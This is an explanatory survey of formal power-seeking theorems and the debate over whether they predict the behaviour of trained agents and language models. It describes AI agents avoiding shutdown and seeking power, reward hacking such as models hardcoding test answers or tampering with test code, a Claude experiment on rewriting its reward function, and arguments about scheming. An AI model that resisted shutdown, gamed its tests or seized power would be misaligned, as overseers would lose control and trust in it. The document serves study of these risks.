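A larger example makes it easier to see what these results depend on. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a hallway from which it can reach any of 999 other lasting outcomes. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of shutdown |
|---|---|
| Takes the best of all 1,000 outcomes | 1/1000 |
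| Samples *k* outcomes at random and takes the best of them | 1/1000 |
| Takes an outcome at random | 1/1000 |
| Compares only the two states one step away | 1/2 |
| Picks its first action at random | 1/2 |

In the second row, if *k* is 10, shutdown has a 10/1000 chance of being in the sample and then a 1/10 chance of being the best of the ten, which gives 1/1000 again. The agent that looks only at the next states compares the rewards for shutdown and the hallway, and either is equally likely to be higher.

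The first three agents shut down equally often, even though they differ in how well they pursue their goals. The optimal agent gets an average reward of 0.999, the agent that samples ten outcomes gets 0.91, and the one that picks at random gets 0.5. All three avoid shutdown because they choose among distant outcomes, nearly all of which require staying on. The last two agents choose between actions or nearby states instead, and shutdown is one of their two options.

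The two agents shut down equally often on average, but they differ when a designer writes a reward function that makes shutdown the best outcome. The optimal agent then always shuts down, while the agent that picks an outcome at random still does so only once in a thousand times, because it ignores the reward. In this example, optimality doesn't cause the tendency to avoid shutdown, but it does affect whether a designer can override it.

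The agent that picks an outcome at random must also be competent enough to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. If the hallway had ten off switches in a row instead of one, and the agent faced the same choice at each, an agent that acted at random would get past all of them only once in 1,024 attempts, while an agent that picked a random destination would nearly always stay on.

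An agent's ability therefore matters mainly because it determines how many outcomes the agent can reach. If an agent knows how to reach only nine of the 999 other outcomes, and takes the best outcome it knows, it will shut down for one reward function in ten. If it knows how to reach 99, it will shut down for one in a hundred. The tendency to avoid shutdown grows steadily with the number of outcomes the agent can reach, and there is no threshold at which it begins.

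### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. The game was notoriously hard for AI systems because the player has to do many things right before scoring any points.

At the start, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that going down the ladder were the only way to survive. An agent that picked its first action by the immediate reward for that action would usually die, because at least four times as many shuffled reward functions favor one of the other four actions as favor going down. An agent that chose among later outcomes would usually survive, because a dead player can't reach most of those outcomes. The same theorem therefore gives opposite predictions depending on whether the agent chooses among first actions or later outcomes.

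The theorem also covers some agents that learn by trial and error. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has 100 trials to learn the rewards of five actions. It usually repeats the action that has looked best so far, but in a fraction *ε* of trials it tries one of the other four at random. The chance that it never tries the best action is at most (1 − *ε*/4)^100, or about 0.6 percent if *ε* is 0.2. The agent may not learn the optimal action, but it is redirectable enough for the same four-to-one result to hold.

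Turner and Tadepalli mainly analyze whether an agent leaves the first room, based on the screen it sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible for an agent that has left the room, because there are more places to be and more items to carry. If every screen can have any reward, an agent that maximizes the reward of the final screen will leave the room for the great majority of reward functions. An agent that picks a final screen at random and knows how to get there will also tend to leave.

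Since nobody writes a separate reward for every possible screen, Turner and Tadepalli also consider a more realistic reward function with only four adjustable numbers: the values of each key, sword, torch and amulet that the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. A player who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. The key's value can therefore be swapped with that of any of the other three items, so at least three times as many versions of the reward function favor leaving as favor staying.

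A trained agent's behavior depends on how well its training algorithm explores. DQN, an influential algorithm from 2015, scored zero on this game in published tests. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never got the first key. If so, it never received a reward for any item, and changing the items' values could not have changed what it learned. DQN is therefore not retargetable away from the first room. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If the agent stayed in the first room because keys were worth more than swords, swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. (In the paper, the player can also finish with both items, in which case a perfect maximizer would leave the first room whenever both values were positive.) Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm from 2021 that explores much more thoroughly, to be more retargetable still.

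This analysis combines proofs with informal argument, and Turner and Tadepalli didn't train agents to check it. They assume the reward depends only on the items the player holds at a fixed final step. For the algorithm that explores three more rooms, they also assume that every item has a different positive value and that the agent goes for a more valuable item if it knows how to get it. These assumptions exclude a reward function that is zero everywhere, under which the agent would probably stay in the first room because nothing would teach it to leave.

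The comparison between algorithms leads them to expect better training methods to be more retargetable, since people value a method partly because it can produce agents for many different tasks. In 2022, they thought training an agent to complete a task was not yet dangerous, because reinforcement learning agents could not learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes. They expected this to change once the methods reached "a certain level". Language-model agents now carry out much longer sequences of actions than the agents they had in mind, so that reassurance is out of date. However, the prediction that such agents will seek power was always more speculative than the theorem.

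Part of the speculation is that a highly trained agent will have goals of its own, and that different reward functions will give it different goals. Turner and Tadepalli also list cases in which their results don't apply or aren't worrying. An agent may seek power for good reasons, such as a map-making robot whose owners want it to keep itself running. An agent's decisions may not be retargetable, or may be retargetable only between immediate actions. They also expect, but haven't proved, that a procedure that gets closer and closer to a power-seeking one will show the same tendency after a finite time. Such a result would matter for methods that reach an optimal policy only in the limit.

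Turner said in the 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* that this later paper treats reward functions more realistically, but came to doubt that either paper describes trained networks well.

### Goals that fit the training

Turner and Tadepalli count over all the settings in an orbit, but developers choose rewards that encourage what they want and then train the agent until it behaves well. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) concludes that this may not remove the tendency to seek power, because training leaves open what the agent will want in situations it has never met.

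The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions are optimal in the states it visits during training. The training reward may be only one of many members.

Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent pursuing the coin would have behaved identically to one pursuing the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned to play the game well, but with a different goal than its designers intended.

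Now suppose the trained agent reaches a new state where it can shut down or stay on. The shutdown state and every state it can reach by staying on are also new to it. The rewards of these states had no effect during training, so swapping those rewards produces another reward function that fits the training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar use such swaps to direct the agent away from shutdown.

In their model, the agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return repeatedly to a *recurrent* state and collect that state's reward each time. Let *V* be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to a recurrent state *s*, and suppose *V* is greater than 1. If shutting down is optimal, its reward must be higher than the reward for *s*, because otherwise the agent would do better by returning to *s*. If the two rewards are swapped, staying on becomes better, because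 the agent can collect the higher reward *V* times instead of the lower reward once.

Whether *V* is greater than 1 depends on how much the agent cares about the future. If the agent can first reach *s* on its tenth step and then stays there forever, *V* is γ⁹ + γ¹⁰ + …, or γ⁹/(1 − γ). This is about 3.9 when γ is 0.9, but only 0.67 when γ is 0.8. As γ approaches 1, *V* grows without limit for every recurrent state the agent can reach.

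Each recurrent state for which *V* is greater than 1 provides one swap. If there are *n* such states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in the set. That is 90 percent of the goals with nine such states and 99.9 percent with 999. These fractions are shares of the shuffled versions of each reward function, so they can be read as probabilities only if training is equally likely to produce each version.

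Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, the agent cares enough about the future, and no reward is negative. The proof needs the last assumption because an agent that gets negative reward in every available state has a reason to shut down. Suppose the reward is −1 for shutdown and −10 for every other state. The agent prefers to shut down. If we swap the reward for shutdown with that of a state where the agent could go next and stay forever, shutdown gives −10 and the other state gives −1. But at γ = 0.95, staying in that state forever adds up to −20, so the agent still prefers to shut down.

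They also assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. CoinRun gives a reason to doubt the random choice. Besides getting the coin and reaching the end, the set contains goals such as reaching the end in familiar levels and jumping on the spot in all others, because nothing in training constrains the rewards of unfamiliar states. There are vastly more of these arbitrary goals than sensible ones, yet the agent learned to do something simple that had gone together with reward. Training seems to favor some compatible goals heavily over others, so counting goals is a poor guide to which one an agent will have. This doesn't prove that trained agents accept shutdown, since an agent has to stay in the game to reach the end of a level.

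Krakovna and Kramar also keep the assumption of optimality. Their agent need not optimize the reward its designers chose, but in the new situation it still acts optimally for the goal it has learned. The proof that the swap works depends on this optimality. Turner and Tadepalli's more general theorem might allow a version for imperfect agents, but someone would have to show that such agents respond to the swap too.

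Thorstad notes that both papers build on Turner and colleagues' model, and he expects many objections to that model to apply to the papers too.

### Whether a language model meets the conditions

Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with two requirements. The agent has to choose among outcomes, and changing some parameter has to redirect it toward different outcomes. For a language model, the parameter could be the reward function that developers use in training or the prompt that gives the finished model its task.

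Language models are redirectable in an everyday sense, since what they appear to aim at depends heavily on the prompt. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how far a prompt can move behavior that looks like power-seeking. He gave six models from the Qwen3 family 76 written scenarios about topics such as avoiding shutdown, evading monitoring and self-copying. Each prompt ended with one of two short additions. The first told the model to prioritize completing its objective and to keep control of the resources it needed. The second told it to be transparent and accept being overridden, and explicitly forbade resisting shutdown. Another language model then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed a power-seeking strategy.

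The larger of the two models trained to follow instructions did so in about 82 percent of valid answers with the first addition and 3 percent with the second. For the raw version, which lacked this training, the figures were 60 and 25 percent. The smaller models showed a similar contrast. This fits Turner and Tadepalli's expectation that training a system to be more useful also makes it easier to redirect. Size had no consistent effect. The gap between the two additions was wider in the larger model for the instruction-following versions, but narrower for the raw versions and those trained to reason at length. Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few percentage points, because the test is small and may be sensitive to wording.

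These results show that prompts strongly influence what models write, but they don't show that models are retargetable in the sense the theorem requires. The additions to the prompt directly asked for power-seeking or prohibited it. The theorem is about how changing an agent's final goal changes its attitude to shutdown as a side effect. To test this, researchers would have to give a model many different tasks, say nothing about shutdown or resources, and compare how often it resists shutdown in each. The scenarios also asked for a single written answer, and endorsing a plan in writing is easier than carrying it out.

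A model can be easy to redirect from one task to another and still accept shutdown whatever its task is. Retargetability is always from one particular set of outcomes to another, and changing this model's task doesn't redirect it from accepting shutdown to avoiding it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, just as it doesn't apply to the rule that always picks death. Developers can try to train models to have this disposition. The theorem doesn't imply that they will fail, but it does show why they would have to do it deliberately, since an agent that cares only about the results of its task doesn't have this disposition by default.

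Learning from human writing may also help to prevent power-seeking, because it makes some plans more likely than others before any training on outcomes. The quantilizer in Turner and Tadepalli's proof, by contrast, starts by assigning equal probability to all possible plans. If most of the plans that people write down don't involve seizing power, a model that picks a fairly good plan from among the likely ones may avoid seizing power too, even if most possible plans involve it. Heavy training on outcomes could weaken this effect by making unusual plans more likely whenever they score well.

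Krakovna and Kramar's conditions fit language models less well, partly because it is unclear how to describe the states. If a state is the text so far, every new conversation soon reaches states that never occurred in training, as the result requires. But the proof also requires states that the agent can return to, and the model can never return to an earlier state because the text only gets longer. To apply the result, we would have to describe the model as having goals about states of the world, such as whether a server is running. It is then harder to argue that all the states the model can reach are unlike those in its training.

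In one experiment that Thorstad describes, an agent learned to collect keys as well as to open chests, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that such mistakes become less likely as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments, and that a language model can easily explain why hoarding the keys would miss the point. A model that can explain this may not act on it. But a system that has read about thousands of people accepting being dismissed or overruled has more examples to generalize from than an agent that has seen only one kind of level. Whether it treats its own shutdown as a similar case depends on how it generalizes, which neither theorem predicts.

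Tarsney argues that results which rely on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis, which covers a wide range of both. But Tarsney expects such results to be more predictive if AI agents can gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The thousand-outcome example suggests a possible reason. When one action keeps almost every outcome available and the other keeps only one, many different ways of choosing among outcomes lead to the first action. When both actions leave a similar range of outcomes open, as in most of what language models do for their users, the theorems predict very little.

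## The argument that optimal policies are the wrong model of trained networks

In 2021, Turner and colleagues called optimal policies "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents. Richard Ngo had already told Turner that this was the wrong place to start. Ngo thought optimal policies and skilled agents were different kinds of thing, so proofs about optimal policies might not be even roughly true of skilled agents. Turner argued against this at the time but later decided Ngo was right.

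### Cheat sheets and spherical cows

Turner and Ngo argued in a series of online comments in about 2020, soon after Turner's first theorems. Ngo began with the optimal policy for a human being, which would be whatever arrangement of neurons led to the most descendants. Someone with that brain would probably be born knowing a great deal. Ngo argued that we learn nothing from this about how people behave or how to change their behavior.

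Turner answered that researchers often use learning algorithms that provably reach an optimal policy eventually, so anyone relying on trained policies being suboptimal needs a good explanation of why they would be. He added that it makes sense to study optimal behavior first because it is easier to analyze than nearly optimal behavior.

Ngo replied that almost none of those proofs carry over to neural networks, and that engineers will always choose an algorithm that works over one that comes with a proof. Ngo argued that in anything like the real world, the optimal policy would be "absurdly, impossibly complex" and would take infinite computing power to find. Ngo also argued that you can understand an imperfect player without understanding perfect play. Ngo knew almost nothing about optimal play in the strategy game StarCraft, but could still say confidently that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft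 program, would not take over the world.

Turner compared this objection to interrupting a physicist who is modeling a cow as a sphere to point out that cows aren't spheres. He thought it better to start with the sphere and then ask which differences matter. Ngo answered that some simplified models are useful and others reduce people's understanding, and that Turner had given no reason to think this one was useful. An optimal policy for a small problem is a "cheat sheet", a table with the best action for every situation, whereas skill is the ability to find good actions without such a table.

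An optimal policy resembles a trained network only when the problem is tiny. The whole policy could be written out as a table for tic-tac-toe, which has a few thousand positions. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰, so a strong chess program has to play well in positions that nobody has listed. Ngo compared using optimal policies to drawing conclusions about intelligence from Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. He also compared Turner's model to a model of a cow on a hill that accidentally makes the cow infinitely heavy. Such a model seems to predict that the cow will roll downhill, but it really predicts that the hill will fall into the cow.

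Turner accepted that some reasoning about optimal agents fails in this way. If some convoluted series of actions would turn an agent into a god, nearly every optimal agent would immediately carry it out, but this doesn't help predict the behavior of a real agent that will never discover those actions. He thought avoiding shutdown was different because its advantages are obvious even to people.

Ngo's last objection was stronger, because it applies however intelligent the agent is. Instrumental convergence is about how an agent pursues its learned goals after training, and those goals may be very different from the reward functions used to train it. Ngo imagined that neural networks might be very good at learning rules of conduct but very bad at learning to plan for consequences. They could then score well on almost any reward function without developing instrumental goals.

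A delivery robot, for example, might do well in training by learning to follow the route, hand over the parcel and stop when someone presses a button. If it were trained for a different job, the routes and parcels would change, but it might still stop for the button. The later results on retargetability wouldn't cover such an agent either.

Turner agreed that the difference between rewards and learned goals was important, but he remained "highly skeptical" that the idealized theory made people reason worse. He later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies and that he himself had been "very wrong to disagree". He called his failure to listen "a serious error" that had made his work much less impactful. The note is undated, but it reflects a view of reward that Turner first published in 2022, so he probably wrote it that year or later.

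In the same note, Turner says the theorems are still interesting as claims about an agent's internal utility function, defined over whatever concepts the agent uses to plan. He no longer thinks their value lies in their results about optimal policies for a reward function.

### What reward does to a network

Turner's 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* tells readers to study his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) first. The essay is mainly about *policy-gradient* algorithms, which adjust a network directly according to how well its actions turned out. The simplest is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. After the network takes action *a* in situation *s* and receives reward *r*, REINFORCE changes the network's adjustable numbers θ by

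α × *r* × ∇log π(*a* | *s*).

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network gave the action, and ∇log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction in which to move θ to make the action more likely. The learning rate α is a small number that the developer chooses.

Suppose a robot has a single adjustable number θ and puts a piece of trash in the bin with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−θ)). θ starts at 0, which gives a 50 percent chance, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the robot puts the trash in the bin and gets a reward of 1, the chance rises to about 51 percent. With a reward of 10 it rises to about 62 percent, and with a reward of 0 it stays the same. The reward determines the size of the adjustment to θ, and the robot doesn't need to observe the reward or know that it exists.

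Averaged over many attempts, these adjustments push the network toward higher reward, so the training procedure can fairly be described as optimizing for reward. But Turner argues that the resulting network will not come to value the reward signal itself above everything else, and that a reward function shouldn't be read as a statement of the network's goals. He proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid suggesting that it is something pleasant.

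Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash away. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognizing trash and moving toward it. Eventually the robot is intelligent enough to understand what the button does. If it cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and it would put away less trash.

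This argument relies on instrumental convergence. Turner's robot protects its goal from being changed, a drive that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the robot would probably want control of the button to stop others from altering its values. So Turner's essay gives a reason not to expect agents to seek reward for its own sake, but the agent it describes may still seek power.

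The essay also answers Turner's earlier argument from convergence proofs. *Value iteration*, a standard method for small problems, keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbors. If a drug on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, its value spreads through the table until the agent sets off to get it. But the proof requires the algorithm to take every possibility into account. People who have never tried cocaine don't organize their lives around it, and a real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

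Another objection is that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people don't primarily want fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with it. If the robot's destination is always the only red object in sight, training favors agents that head for red objects just as strongly as it favors agents that want the reward. The same ambiguity arose in CoinRun, where the agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

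The essay's title is broader than its argument. Turner allowed that an agent could come to want reward, and he thought some people do to some extent. He agreed that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that is defined as a reward maximizer, would seize control of its reward. But he didn't think real systems would come to resemble AIXI. He said he hadn't yet analyzed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model already trained on human text.

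### How much Turner withdrew

Turner did not retract any of the proofs. In the 2023 note, he calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims", which are about which policies are optimal for which reward functions and don't depend on how training works. He withdrew the idea that these claims tell us much about the systems people train. In a longer version of the note, he says that reward functions aren't goals, that real policies aren't optimal, and that reward usually serves to update a network.

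Turner also added disclaimers to the 2021 paper, warning that a reward function may not describe a trained agent's goals. His sequel with Tadepalli has a nearly identical warning.

After the NeurIPS conference accepted the sequel in 2022, Turner wrote that the first paper makes the mistake about reward "super strongly" and the sequel makes it less strongly. He thought the sequel had a chance of applying to realistic agents and was informative about decision-makers that "care about things", such as how many diamonds their choices lead to. But he also thought the usual worries about utility maximization were subtly misguided, and he was reluctant to publicize the paper for fear of encouraging them. By September 2024 he was no longer very pessimistic about the technical problem of aligning AI, and he thought most of the remaining risk came from misuse.

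The theorems still hold if an agent's own utility function replaces the reward function. An agent that plans well enough to get the outcome it ranks highest will avoid shutdown under most possible rankings, wherever its ranking came from. The theorems can't show that training produces agents like this, or that their rankings are spread evenly over the possibilities.

For example, suppose shutdown is one of 100 lasting outcomes. Training gives half the agents a firm disposition to accept shutdown, and gives each of the rest a goal that is equally likely to favor any of the outcomes. About 50.5 percent of the agents will accept shutdown, although counting goals alone would give an estimate of 1 percent. The theorem holds for the second half of the agents, but it doesn't cover the first half or predict how large each group will be.

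Turner raised the same problem in comments on a post about Krakovna and Kramar's work on goals that fit the training. Krakovna agreed that reward functions aren't the best way to describe possible goals, and said the post used them because it built on Turner's earlier theorems. She also said it assumed a standard reinforcement learning setup and wasn't meant to apply to language models. Turner at first saw no assumption that excluded them. He changed his mind when someone pointed out that developers often penalize a language model for moving too far from its original behavior during fine-tuning, a penalty the result doesn't allow for. He accepted much of the blame for the confusing terminology.

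### Counting functions

Turner broadened his criticism in an early 2024 essay, which argued that many arguments for AI catastrophe are wrong. He said he had "misdirected thousands of hours" to proving power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning creates reward maximizers. He traced this idea partly to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and he dismissed as nonsense the book's claim that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal.

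In the essay, Turner also argues against *counting arguments*, which infer that training will probably produce a certain kind of system because most possible systems are of that kind. He mainly targets the argument that advanced AI systems will probably scheme, meaning that they will behave well during training to serve hidden goals. Drawing on work by Nora Belrose and Pope, he objects that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't learn anything general.

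Suppose a network has to answer yes or no for each of 1,024 possible inputs, and is trained on the right answers for 1,000 of them. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to answer the other 24, and only one gets them all right. A counting argument would imply that the network does no better than chance on inputs it wasn't trained on. In practice, networks often do much better than that, because training favors some of the functions that fit the data over others.

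Evan Hubinger, who had made counting arguments about scheming, replied that he had always meant to count a network's possible parameter settings, or to weight possible programs by their simplicity, rather than to count functions. This is a better argument, because many more settings may produce a simple function than a complicated one. But Turner responded that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to count them.

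The power-seeking theorems are also based on counting, but of reward functions. The proofs are sound, but the share of reward functions that favor power-seeking isn't the probability that a trained system will seek power.

Turner was objecting to the claim that a language model would become a schemer if developers just made it larger, trained it to predict text, and fine-tuned it a little on human feedback. He said he wasn't giving a positive argument that alignment is easy. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, and he worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. One commenter asked about training a model for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions, until it learned to pursue outcomes in all sorts of situations. Turner agreed that this would be more dangerous, because a developer who trains for agency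 may well succeed, but it still wasn't obvious to him that disaster would follow by default.

### Agents that search

Vanessa Kosoy called the 2024 essay "deeply confused" in a review written around the end of 2025. Kosoy argued that Bostrom had been describing a system that keeps learning while it acts and chooses actions for their long-term consequences, and that a language model with some fine-tuning on human feedback isn't such a system, so its behavior doesn't refute him. Kosoy added that developers had already moved beyond that training method by using reinforcement learning to train models' written reasoning, and that future systems would probably differ even more.

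Kosoy agreed that a trained network often falls short of the policy with the highest reward, but argued that if an AI design would be dangerous even when learning works perfectly, errors in learning are unlikely to make it both safe and highly capable. Kosoy compared relying on such errors to expecting a rocket to reach the moon because of the errors in our equations for its orbit. The comparison is persuasive if the errors are random. But Ngo suggested that training might systematically push networks toward rules of conduct and away from planning, and an error of that kind could make a system safer.

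Another reply concerns AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It has a network that estimates how good a position is, and it also searches through possible continuations before each move. One critic of Turner argued that this makes reward the program's target in the fullest sense. With enough search, the program reaches the ends of games, where the actual reward replaces the network's estimates and corrects their errors. The critic described the network as a cache that reduces the amount of search needed.

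As evidence, the critic cited how such programs play when they are ahead. The reward depends only on winning, so a program will choose a 99 percent chance of winning by half a point over a 95 percent chance of winning by twenty, and Go programs do give up territory to make a win safer. Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from the network's learned estimates, not from searching on the reward directly, so the whole system might still be aiming at something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning.

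The example can't settle this, because in Go winning and getting the reward always go together. But it shows that an optimal policy can be a good model of some trained systems. The more AlphaZero searches, the closer it gets to perfect play, whether we say it wants reward or wants to win. Like other game-playing programs, it can't plan beyond the board. A system that searched as well over a model of the real world would be much closer to the agents in the theorems.

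One reader who accepted many of Turner's criticisms thought they could lead to the opposite mistake. A network *optimized for* high reward isn't necessarily *optimal for* it, and doesn't necessarily choose actions by thinking about reward. But people who learn that policy-gradient training just makes rewarded behavior more likely may wrongly conclude that it can never produce a system that plans. If planning leads to higher reward, training strengthens planning. Another commenter thought that an agent that training has optimized for reward and one that tries to get reward differ only in capability, because a sufficiently strong agent does better if it learns general ways of adapting to whatever is rewarded.

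### Whether newer training restores the older picture

Developers now train language models extensively on tasks whose results a program can check, and the models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Most of the training algorithms are still policy-gradient methods, so Turner's description of what reward does mechanically still applies, but the reward strengthens different computations. In light fine-tuning, a rater's approval strengthens whatever produced one pleasant reply. When the reward comes only after hundreds of steps of programming work, it strengthens whatever kept the model on course through all those steps, which may include making plans and overcoming obstacles.

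These models also became known for *reward hacking*, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program instead of solving the problem. Some people took this as proof that language models do optimize reward. In a 2025 follow-up to his 2022 essay, Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two things. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to meet the literal terms of a task. In *reward optimization*, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. Turner said that nearly everything people had observed was specification gaming, which his 2022 essay wasn't about.

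Turner's main evidence was an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic led a Claude model through increasingly serious kinds of cheating to see whether it would alter its own reward function. It did so in far less than 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the cheating didn't easily spread to tampering with the reward, but weaker evidence about motives, since an agent could choose all its actions for the sake of reward without ever altering the reward function. Turner acknowledged that researchers had no reliable way to test for this motive. Even a model that writes about getting a higher reward may just mean doing well, or may be repeating what it has read about AI.

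Turner withdrew one of his arguments from 2022 because a language model has already read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. He had argued that an agent wouldn't know about reward early in training, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. He also noted that models have learned the stereotype of the clever AI that always seeks reward and might act it out, and that a developer could probably make a model prioritize reward just by telling it to. He therefore considered reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022.

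He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce it spontaneously. He would count himself wrong if a published result showed a system choosing reward over the task, by interfering with the reward signal, more than 70 percent of the time across many kinds of task, without having been trained or told to.

Several readers doubted that the distinction mattered much. One thought that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 really wanted to "solve the task", where "task" meant something closer to what training rewards than to what people intend. On this view, o3 wouldn't necessarily take over its own reward signal if it could, but it would tamper with test code, sometimes in ways that training had never directly rewarded. This reader expected that if the trend from GPT-3 to o3 continued, reinforcement learning could become unsafe for much the same reasons as if models purely optimized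 reward. Others found it quite plausible that a model would come to care about the reward itself, as people can become addicted to drugs.

Predictions about power depend more on whether a model pursues outcomes at all than on whether the outcome it pursues is reward. A model trying to make its program pass the tests and a model trying to get the reward for passing them can both use more time and computing power, and neither can finish if someone switches it off. Outcome-based training therefore makes part of the older picture more plausible, because it encourages models to learn to pursue results. But it doesn't make the models optimal or their goals a random sample of all possible goals.

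The two models would differ once training ended, because a finished model normally receives no reward. The first could carry on as before. One reader of Turner's follow-up guessed that the second might become confused and behave incoherently, which could be a useful warning sign, but agreed that this wouldn't happen if future systems keep learning while people use them.

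## The argument that the theorems prove too little even for ideal agents

Training may not produce agents that maximize anything. Several philosophers argue that even if it produced an advanced AI system that always chose the action with the highest expected utility, the power-seeking theorems would fall well short of showing that the system would endanger humanity. They mostly accept the proofs, but they object to the assumptions about an agent's goals and to the inference that a tendency to seek power would lead to catastrophe.

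### The claim that the risk argument needs

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a leading version of the risk argument. As Thorstad summarizes it, the argument is that by 2070:

- building powerful AI agents will be possible and affordable;
- people will have strong incentives to build them;
- aligned agents, which have the goals people want them to have, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth deploying;
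- some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways;
- this will grow until humanity has lost its power completely;
- that outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence is supposed to support the premises about alignment and power-seeking. If power helps with nearly every goal, it will be hard to find a useful goal that gives an agent no reason to want power.

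Thorstad accepts that power helps with many goals, but even if many agents would therefore pursue some power, they might not pursue enough to harm anyone. The risk argument needs the stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, which is a mild way of pursuing power, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because it doesn't appeal to most people.

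One informal argument for the stronger claim is that developers will soon deploy misaligned agents. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An agent that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed the loss.

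The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumors so it can run more trials. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and it refused for the right moral reasons. He argues that mistakes this large are likely in systems that need their goals hard-coded as simple instructions, but not in systems that understand what people mean. This is a good reply to Russell's example, but a refusal in conversation is weaker evidence of how a system would act.

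### What the theorem leaves out

Thorstad's main formal target is the 2021 theorem that optimal policies keep options open for most ways of shuffling a reward function. He objects that the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown, which matters at a later step of the risk argument. Shutdown avoidance would explain why people couldn't simply switch off a system already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that a system would try. Turner and colleagues did conjecture that farsighted optimal policies would gather resources at the expense of other agents. But an agent can value its options without taking everything to protect them, and an agent with a benign goal, such as saving the whales, can also seek a better position to pursue it.

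Thorstad also argues that, if the counting argument worked, the danger would be easy to remove. Suppose shutdown is one of ten lasting outcomes, and rewards are independent and identically distributed. A farsighted optimal agent shuts down for one reward function in ten. Now suppose we replace the shutdown state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a network of states the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states, it contains 90 of the 99 lasting outcomes, so the agent goes there for about 91 percent of reward functions.

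If this result holds, it provides a simple safety measure. Anyone who rejects it will probably say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are all much alike and value them about equally. But then the number of states no longer determines what the agent does, so the argument that shutdown is unlikely because it is only one state also fails.

A defender of the theorem can explain why the states are alike, but the explanation relies on an assumption about what the agent cares about, and the theorem was supposed to do without one. An agent that cares about the outside world can't affect it from anywhere in Dreamland, so all of Dreamland is about as useful to it as being switched off. This is a good reason to expect that particular agent to avoid both.

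Thorstad's most basic objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. If an agent values shutdown at 3 and no other state above 2, it shuts down, even though most ways of shuffling those values would lead it to stay on. The shuffled versions matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad gives the example of someone who could help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two values would make this person a robber, but that doesn't show that they came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of shufflings that favor a crime without making a crime much more likely.

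Turner came to a similar view by thinking about how training works. Thorstad adds that a superintelligent system could conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity even if its moral learning were far from perfect. But a system could reach that conclusion without acting on it, so this part of the argument also needs a premise about motivation.

An earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), raised five objections. The 2026 paper keeps two of them, that the theorems support the wrong premise and that the threat is easy to fix. Two others, that the theorems ignore the choices of human designers and that they model agents without moral understanding or motivation, have no separate headings there but reappear in the objection about shuffled values. The 2026 paper also adds the reply to the informal argument from misalignment.

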